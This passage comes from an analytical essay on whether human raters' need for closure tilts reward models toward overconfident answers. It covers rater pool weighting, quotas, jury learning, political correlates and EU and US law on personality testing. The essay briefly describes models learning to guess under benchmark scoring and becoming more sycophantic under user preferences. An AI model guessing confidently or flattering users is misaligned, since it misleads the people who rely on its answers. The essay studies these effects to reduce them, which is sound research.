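Wang and colleagues then discarded many of these small preferences. They averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, as well as 10% on which raters disagreed widely. If two raters slightly prefer the decisive answer and one slightly prefers the hedged answer, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. This filter removes many of the pairs on which need for closure would matter most, along with the disagreement that could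 reveal its effect.

One method of training reward models gives strong preferences more weight. It counts a pair rated "much better" three times as much as one rated "slightly better", and it scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Earlier experiments found that people who want closure tend to be more confident in their judgments. If such raters choose "much better" more often, they could have a disproportionate influence on the reward model, although averaging across raters limits this.

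Answer length makes it harder to tell why voters on Chatbot Arena mark down uncertainty. Caveats add words, but longer answers tend to win there, so a dislike of length can't easily explain the penalty. However, uncertain answers may be short for other reasons, as in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, and lose because they say too little.

LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, adds answer length and the numbers of headings and lists to its Bradley–Terry calculation. This separates a model's strength from the advantage it gets from longer or better formatted answers. Researchers could add a measure of decisiveness in the same way to estimate *a*. If they also had raters' closure scores, they could add the product of decisiveness and closure to estimate *g*. They would still need to control for correctness, and controlling for length could hide the value of a useful caveat.

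Models may also choose the wrong words for uncertainty even without a bias toward sounding firm. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to pick phrases such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain" for simulated predictions. The models mostly chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers. They were worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood, and giving them the relevant statistics directly didn't solve the problem. Changing the raters may not help much, although human feedback could have contributed to the problem.

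Benchmarks can reward guessing even without raters. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Developers who use the first kind of scoring to choose between versions of a model will tend to select the one that guesses.

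### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

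These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it answers 177 of the other 300 wrongly and abstains on 123, while a rate of 4% means that it answers 12 wrongly and abstains on 288. The rate misses some guessing because lucky guesses count as correct answers. The models may also fail on different questions, some of which prompt more guessing than others.

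Chatbots are usually trained with human feedback. If Gemini 4 Argon was too, its 4% rate in Artificial Analysis's test means that such feedback doesn't inevitably make models guess. Developers seem able to outweigh any effect of raters' preferences, for instance by rewarding a model for abstaining when it doesn't know the answer.

The range doesn't show how much raters influence guessing, because the models also differ in their training data, reward rules and effort settings. These figures are no evidence that Google's raters have a lower need for closure than OpenAI's, though that is possible. To isolate the raters' effect, a developer would have to train two copies of the same starting model on judgments of the same answers, using a different pool of raters for each copy and keeping everything else fixed, and then compare how often the copies guess.

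## Whether to profile or balance rater pools

Developers can respond to raters' need for closure by changing who rates the answers, how much each rating counts, or what the raters do. Profiling (measuring raters' traits) and balancing (matching the pool to a chosen mix of traits) can remove the part of a preference for decisive answers that comes from an unusual pool, but not the probably larger part that nearly all raters share. Changing the task can reduce both parts, though it usually makes each comparison more expensive.

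| Response | What it could fix | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pool alone | Nothing | Nothing | Any tilt remains, and its size stays unknown |
| Screen out extreme scorers | A few unusually strong reactions | A closure score for each applicant | Fewer raters, legal risk |
| Recruit to quotas | A gap between the pool and a target group | Scores for all applicants and a target distribution | Rejected applicants, and a motive to fake answers |
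| Weight or model raters | The same gap, after rating has finished | A score for each rater, or many choices from each | Noisier estimates |
| Change the task | Missed errors, haste, unclear standards | Fact-checkers, time, better instructions | Fewer comparisons for the same money |

### Leaving the pool alone, screening and quotas

Doing nothing can be reasonable, because trait effects in annotation studies are mostly small. If g, the trait-by-feature interaction, is 0.06, a pool half a standard deviation above average in need for closure picks the decisive answer more often than an average pool, but by less than one percentage point. However, collecting more data won't remove that error, and heavy optimization can amplify it. With the weak penalty from the earlier example (0.1), the error would raise the share of decisive answers a chatbot gives from 50% to 57%.

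Screening out extreme scorers achieves very little. If a company turns away the tenth of applicants with the highest need for closure, the average among the rest falls by about 0.2 standard deviations. If g is 0.2, this lowers the decisive answer's win rate in the earlier worked example from 62% to 61%. Turning away equal shares from both ends would leave the average unchanged. Screening also removes people who might be good at the job, since those high in need for closure sometimes follow clear instructions more closely than others.

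Quotas can correct the average if applicants answer honestly. In the opening illustration, high-closure raters choose the decisive answer 80% of the time and low-closure raters 40% of the time. If three quarters of applicants are high-closure, a company that wants 500 of each has to screen 2,000 people and reject 1,000. Its pool then chooses the decisive answer 60% of the time, instead of 70% without quotas. At one minute per applicant and $15 an hour, the screening costs only $500.

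Faking could undo most of this. In the example, low-closure applicants all get in, while high-closure applicants have a one in three chance, and they can easily guess what a statement like "I dislike unpredictable situations" measures. If a fifth of the high-closure applicants answer as if they were low-closure, 300 of the 800 people who appear low-closure are really high-closure. The pool is then about 69% high-closure, only slightly below the 75% the company started with. Raters have much less reason to lie if the company measures the trait after hiring and promises that scores won't affect anyone's work.

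### What weighting costs

Weighting keeps all the raters but counts some more than others. When training the reward model, the developer multiplies the loss for each choice by the weight of the rater who made it. A rater's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by the group's share of the pool.

Suppose 750 of 1,000 raters are high-closure and the target is an even split. Each high-closure rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and each low-closure rater gets 0.5/0.25, or 2. The weighted preference for the decisive answer is 60%, the same as with quotas. The cost is that the estimate now depends heavily on 250 people. A standard formula expresses this as an effective sample size, where w is each rater's weight:

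effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 1,333, so the effective sample size is 750. The weighted result is about as noisy as one from 750 equally weighted raters. The effective sample size falls quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided.

| High-closure share of 1,000 raters | Weight, high-closure | Weight, low-closure | Effective sample size |
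|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 960 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 2 | 750 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |

The loss is easier to justify in a larger pool, because adding raters reduces noise but not bias. Correcting a pool whose average score is half a standard deviation too high shrinks the effective sample by about 22% if scores are normally distributed. With 50 matched pairs per rater and the earlier guess about how much tastes vary, weighting makes the estimate of the average preference more accurate once the pool has more than about 11 raters if g is 0.2, or about 110 if g is 0.06. Large rating projects easily exceed both numbers, so their main obstacles are getting honest scores and knowing what the target should be.

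Measurement error limits the correction too. Weighting on the fifteen-item scale, which has a reliability of 0.87, would remove about 87% of the gap in the underlying trait. Weighting on the six-item measure from the refusal experiment would remove about 76%.

A simpler correction needs no individual scores at all. If researchers already have a good estimate of g, a developer can subtract the expected tilt from the reward model:

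corrected gap = learned gap − g × (pool mean − target mean) × (difference in decisiveness)

In the earlier example, the reward model learned a gap of 0.6 from a pool half a standard deviation above average. Subtracting 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 gives 0.5, the gap an average pool would have produced. The pool's mean can come from an anonymous survey, and no rater loses influence. The weak point is g, which could differ a lot between medical questions and trivia, or between sets of instructions. The developer also needs a program that measures how decisive an answer is.

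### Modeling raters without a questionnaire

Developers can also estimate each rater's taste for decisive answers from the rater's own choices. The earlier formula changes only slightly:

logit P(A beats B for rater i) = q(A) − q(B) + (a + u_i)·(d(A) − d(B))

Here u_i is how much more weight rater i gives to decisiveness than the average rater, for whatever reason. It replaces g·z_i, the part of that difference that a closure questionnaire could predict.

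An estimate of one rater's taste for decisiveness has to allow for luck. Suppose raters give decisiveness an average weight of 0.5, with a variance of 0.29, and one rater picks the decisive answer in 40 of 50 matched pairs. Those choices alone imply a weight of 1.39. A model that also uses the average and variance across raters lowers the estimate toward the average, to about 1.12. If the rater had picked the decisive answer in four of only five pairs, the same 80% rate would give an estimate of about 0.67, because five choices are weak evidence of an unusual taste.

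Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to whole panels. Their program learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item, using the item's text, the annotator's past labels and the annotator's recorded background. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The program draws annotators who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines those predictions. The developer could instead fill half the seats with raters whose past choices lean toward decisive answers and half with raters whose choices don't, without giving anyone a personality test.

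A developer using a latent-variable reward model doesn't need to specify which difference between raters matters. The model that Sriyash Poddar and colleagues published in 2024 summarizes a handful of a person's comparisons as a short list of numbers, then uses them to score new answers. If raters differ a lot in their taste for decisiveness, some combination of the numbers may track it. Researchers could check by changing the numbers and seeing whether the gap between the scores of "Harrisburg." and "Most likely Harrisburg" widens.

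These methods are clearly better than a questionnaire for correcting a tilt. Even if g is 0.2, need for closure explains only about 14% of the stable differences in taste assumed here, while u_i covers all of them. But the methods need rater identifiers and dozens of choices per person, including enough pairs in which one answer hedges and the other doesn't. Community Alignment, with a median of 67 comparisons per rater, has enough choices, though perhaps not enough of these pairs.

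The methods can't explain the tilt, however. A rater who knows a lot of history and a rater who hates open questions may have the same u_i on questions about Pennsylvania, and a developer might want to respect one reason and correct for the other. The methods also can't show whether the pool's average taste is unusual. The developer would need people from the target population to judge some of the same pairs. That would be a better use of a few hundred participants than asking them about their daily routines.

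### Changing the task

Scoring correctness separately is probably the most useful change. In the earlier calculation, a false but decisive answer beat a true but hedged one 39% of the time with a low-closure rater and 44% of the time with a high-closure rater. If separate fact-checkers identified the true answer 90% of the time, and their verdict settled any comparison between a true answer and a false one, the false answer would win 10% of the time with either kind of rater. Raters would still choose based on taste between equally correct answers, where the stakes are lower.

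Allowing ties does little to reduce the tilt toward decisive answers. Suppose a rater picks the decisive answer 62% of the time when forced to choose. In a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a moderate tendency to declare ties might give 50% wins for the decisive answer, 27% for the hedged one and 23% ties. If the developer discards the ties, the decisive answer wins 65% of the remaining comparisons, slightly more than before. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, the decisive answer's share is again about 62%. Ties are still worth recording, because they show where raters have only a weak preference and a small bias could change the result.

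Giving raters more time should help if time pressure is part of the cause. Doubling the time per pair at the same hourly wage doubles the price of each comparison, so a fixed budget buys half as many. If each rater judges 25 matched pairs instead of 50, the variance of the estimated average taste rises by about a quarter, slightly less than it does when weighting a pool in which 75% of raters are high-closure. A reward model also needs to cover many different prompts, so losing half the comparisons could hurt in other ways.

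Telling raters to prefer hedged answers would replace one bias with another. For a question about Pennsylvania's capital, "Harrisburg" is true, well documented and more useful without caveats. A better rule is to prefer the answer whose confidence matches the evidence, which favors the plain answer about Pennsylvania and a careful one about a disputed drug interaction. Raters can apply this rule only if they know how strong the evidence is, so it works best alongside fact-checking.

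When a question has a known answer, developers can reward justified uncertainty without asking raters. One method penalizes the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, scored as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on some type of question. If it always claims certainty, its average penalty is 0.20. If it always states 80% confidence, its average penalty is 0.16, and any other fixed confidence gives a higher average. Raters' personalities don't affect this penalty, but much of what people ask chatbots has no known answer.

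### Which people the pool should resemble

Balancing a rater pool requires a target population, and the obvious candidates are the public, the product's users and the people best at telling true from false. These groups could differ in need for closure, so a pool that matches one may be biased relative to another.

The strongest argument for letting the public decide is about legitimacy. A chatbot's habits affect people who never chose to use it, such as patients whose doctor consults one. Many questions of style have no correct answer for an expert to find, so somebody has to decide them. Coyne argues that a single rater has no authority to do this, but that a random or representative group might, probably only if the developer consents to the group having it. On this view, if most people want fewer caveats, they have some right to get what they want.

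A random sample of the public also balances need for closure automatically, along with every trait nobody has thought to measure. Developers therefore need a closure questionnaire mainly when their sampling has failed. But later quality checks can make a representative pool less representative. As Coyne points out, agreement between raters is a poor test of quality when their job is to represent a population that disagrees. A company that drops raters who often dissent could remove the minority who like caveats.

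The argument for matching raters to users is that users live with the answers. Emergency planners may need a firm recommendation within seconds, while historians may want every competing account, and the average member of the public is a poor guide to what either group needs. Users also know what they will do with an answer, so they can judge how useful a caveat is. But what users like in the moment may not serve them well. Participants in PRISM-X preferred models that had become more sycophantic, and a company that selects raters to resemble its keenest customers could easily train a chatbot that confirms whatever those customers already believe.

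When a question has a factual answer, people who are good at telling true from false have the best claim to be raters. Philadelphia was not the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850, even if most raters think it was, and liking an answer doesn't protect a user who takes two incompatible medicines. On this view raters supply evidence about what is true, and Coyne notes that developers may then exclude people who lack the relevant expertise.

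That argument supports testing raters' accuracy rather than their personality. In the refusal experiment, need for closure explained about 1.4% of the variation in how well people separated true answers from false ones. Keeping the half of a pool with the lower need for closure would therefore improve its average discernment by about 0.1 standard deviations. Keeping the half that did better on a direct test of discernment would improve it by about 0.6 standard deviations, even if the test's reliability were only 0.6. The direct test is also easier to defend to the people it excludes.

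If raters only extend the designers' judgment, the pool doesn't need to be representative, as long as its members follow the rules. Developers can use items they have labeled themselves to check whether raters do so. If some of those items were matched pairs of firm and hedged answers, developers could spot raters who follow their own taste instead of the instructions.

One project can use all of these roles. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the role that suits each. For hedging, tested fact-checkers could decide whether an answer is right and whether its hedges are justified, while a representative sample could decide how brief or blunt the wording should be. A single pool balanced on one trait would do neither job especially well.

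### A reference distribution from Twin-2K-500

If the target is the American public, a developer can compare raters with the 2,058 participants in *Twin-2K-500*, who averaged 3.52 on the fifteen-item closure scale, with a standard deviation of 0.65 and a median of 3.60. They answered on a five-point scale, whereas Roets and Van Hiel used six points, so the developer should give raters the five-point version. Converting the average to a six-point scale gives about 4.15, but people may not use the two formats in the same way.

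Suppose 200 raters take the five-point version and average 3.85. Their average is 0.33 points, or half a standard deviation, above the reference group's, with a margin of error of about 0.09 points. If g is 0.2, this difference adds 0.1 to the log odds of choosing the decisive answer. Because the reference group's individual answers are public, a developer could also compare the full distributions of scores, or weight raters on closure together with age and education.

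The reference group represents the public imperfectly. The researchers recruited it through Prolific and matched it to the population only on age, sex and ethnicity. Among participants, 16.8% called themselves very liberal and 6.7% very conservative. They had to complete four surveys, which took about two and a half hours in total, and roughly 18% of those who finished the first didn't finish the last. People who finish a long project may differ in need for closure from those who drop out.

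If Prolific users differ from the public in need for closure, a rater pool hired there will share the difference with the reference group, and comparing the two will make the pool look normal. Reweighting the reference group by political views would remove some of the difference, but not the part that comes from the kind of people who take surveys for money.

The dataset also includes a thirteen-item measure of people's tendency to present themselves in a good light. Anyone could check how strongly it correlates with the closure scores. A strong correlation would be a reason for caution about using the closure scale where applicants have something to gain.

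Its main purpose is to let language models imitate the participants, so a developer could simulate how people with known closure scores would judge pairs of answers. This would be a poor way to study a small personality effect, because the simulations lose too much of the disagreement between people. They matched participants' answers on held-out tasks with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when people repeated the tasks themselves. Random guessing scored 59.2%, so the simulations closed only about 56% of the gap between guessing and human consistency. They also understated some differences between people. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical risky vaccine, compared with 4% of their simulated versions.

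### The link with political views

Selecting raters on need for closure would also change a pool's political makeup. *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition* (Jost, 2003) pooled 88 samples from 12 countries, with 22,818 cases. Needs for order, structure and closure correlated with conservatism at 0.26, so they share about 7% of their variation with it. Intolerance of ambiguity and dogmatism, taken together, correlated with conservatism at 0.34.

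A mild screen would only slightly change the pool's political makeup. Suppose half of a company's applicants are conservative and the correlation between need for closure and conservatism is 0.26. If the company rejects the highest-scoring tenth, about 68% of the rejected applicants will be conservative, and the conservative share of the pool will fall from 50% to 48%. If it keeps only the lower-scoring half, the share will fall to about 42%. That larger shift would be hard to justify for a chatbot that answers questions about abortion or taxes, especially if the company didn't disclose what it was screening for.

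The link with conservatism may be confined to social rather than economic attitudes, at least in Western countries, as Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) note in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. *Investigating Connections between Need for Cognitive Closure and Climate Change Concern*, a study of college students, did report significant correlations between need for closure and several dimensions of conservatism. It also linked need for closure to worry about climate change, so screening raters for the trait could affect how a pool judges answers about climate change.

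Bowes and colleagues also give a reason not to treat a high closure score as evidence that someone ignores facts. Their team included researchers who had published on both sides of the debate about whether conservatives think more rigidly. They listed 44 measures of rigidity, including need for closure, and kept only the one everyone accepted, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see new evidence.

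In two studies totaling 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.26 implies a larger difference in need for closure, with people right of the midpoint scoring about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people left of it. A company that uses the questionnaire to select raters who respond to evidence would therefore exclude many conservatives, even though their behavior was barely more rigid than liberals'. The studies covered only political beliefs, so the gap in rigidity could be larger or smaller on other topics.

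### The case for and against profiling

The best argument for profiling is that it can reveal a bias that would otherwise stay hidden. A developer who moves a project to a new vendor and sees the preference for decisive answers rise can't tell whether the answers, the instructions or the raters changed. The short scale costs about 25 cents per rater at $15 an hour and would help the developer find out. A finding that need for closure makes no difference would also be useful.

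The arguments against profiling are that the effect of need for closure is probably small, that raters can fake their answers, and that personality records can be kept after the project ends. A vendor could later use closure scores to decide who gets urgent work or who seems likely to complain. Raters often depend on the platform for income, so it is hard for them to refuse to be profiled.

Most of the benefit can be had without keeping profiles of individual raters. One study of a few hundred paid volunteers could estimate g. If g were large enough to matter, an anonymous survey of each new pool would provide the average needed for the correction described above. Routine individual profiling would be worthwhile only if g were large and varied so much between people or tasks that an average was no use, and nothing so far suggests that.

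### European law

Companies with raters in the European Union may not be free to profile them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers digital platforms that organize paid work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It applies to online work as well as deliveries, to the self-employed as well as employees, and to foreign platforms if the work takes place in the EU. The directive probably covers many annotation platforms but may not cover a laboratory that employs its own raters directly.

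Article 7 bars these platforms from using such systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". They also may not process data to infer a worker's political opinions, health or disability. The ban applies from the start of recruitment and covers any automated system that supports decisions affecting workers. It could easily cover automatically rejecting applicants for their closure scores.

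It is unclear whether a trait score counts as data on a psychological state. Psychologists distinguish passing states from lasting traits, and on that reading a closure score falls outside the ban. But the directive doesn't define "psychological state", and a court might not accept that a platform may record a worker's lasting dislike of uncertainty but not a passing one. Several questionnaire items are also directly about feelings such as discomfort and irritation. No court appears to have ruled on this.

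The wording is much more restrictive for measures of temporary need for closure. Software that inferred from a rater's mouse movements that they were tired and impatient, then paused their work, would be processing data on a psychological state even under the narrow reading. That is unfortunate, since pausing tired raters might improve the data more than screening on personality would. Giving everyone regular breaks achieves much the same thing without monitoring.

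Consent doesn't solve the problem, because Article 7 contains no exception for it. The European Union explains in the directive's preamble that platform workers often can't refuse without harming their position, so platforms shouldn't rely on their consent to process personal data with these systems. An anonymous survey that affects nobody's work is much safer. Estimating raters' tastes from their choices falls in between, and is easier to defend if the estimates only adjust the reward model and never influence who gets work.

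Governments had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Haász (2026) reported two days later in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of it into law. According to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by December 1, and France's labor minister had said France would be late. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)).

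A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, so the ban does not yet apply to them in most of the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. A closure score linked to an identifiable rater is personal data, so the company needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for collecting it, and may collect no more than that purpose requires. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which could include refusing them paid work.

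The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this can include data that reveal them indirectly. A closure score probably reveals too little about politics to qualify. With a correlation of 0.26, guessing that raters who score above average are conservative and the rest are not would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A company that used the score because it predicts politics would have a much weaker argument that the extra protection doesn't apply.

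Breaches of Article 7 can be fined up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026, more than three months before the directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to fire drivers.

### US rules on personality tests

American law generally allows personality tests in hiring but limits how employers use them. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations before a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a test designed partly to diagnose mental illness counted as a medical examination, even though the company said it was only measuring personality. The closure scale measures ordinary personality and isn't designed to diagnose anything, so it probably wouldn't count as a medical examination.

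The scale could still be challenged under another part of the ADA, which restricts selection standards that tend to screen out people with disabilities unless those standards are related to the job and necessary for the business. Six of the fifteen items are about order and predictability. Some autistic people and people with anxiety disorders may score high on these because of their condition. An employer would then have to show that low scorers are better raters, which would be difficult with the existing evidence.

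Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts tests that disproportionately exclude people by race, sex, religion or national origin. A common rule of thumb treats a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose one group scores half a standard deviation higher than another on the closure scale. If the company rejects only scores as high as those of the lower-scoring group's top tenth, 78% of the higher-scoring group and 90% of the lower-scoring group pass, which is within the rule. If it accepts only scores below the lower-scoring group's average, the rates are 31% and 50%, which is outside it. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order didn't change the statute or stop individuals from suing.

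Federal law generally doesn't protect applicants for private jobs from discrimination over their politics, although Washington, D.C., and some states do. More importantly, Title VII and the ADA's employment rules mostly cover employees and job applicants, and many American raters are independent contractors. So a platform could often screen these contractors on need for closure with little legal risk.
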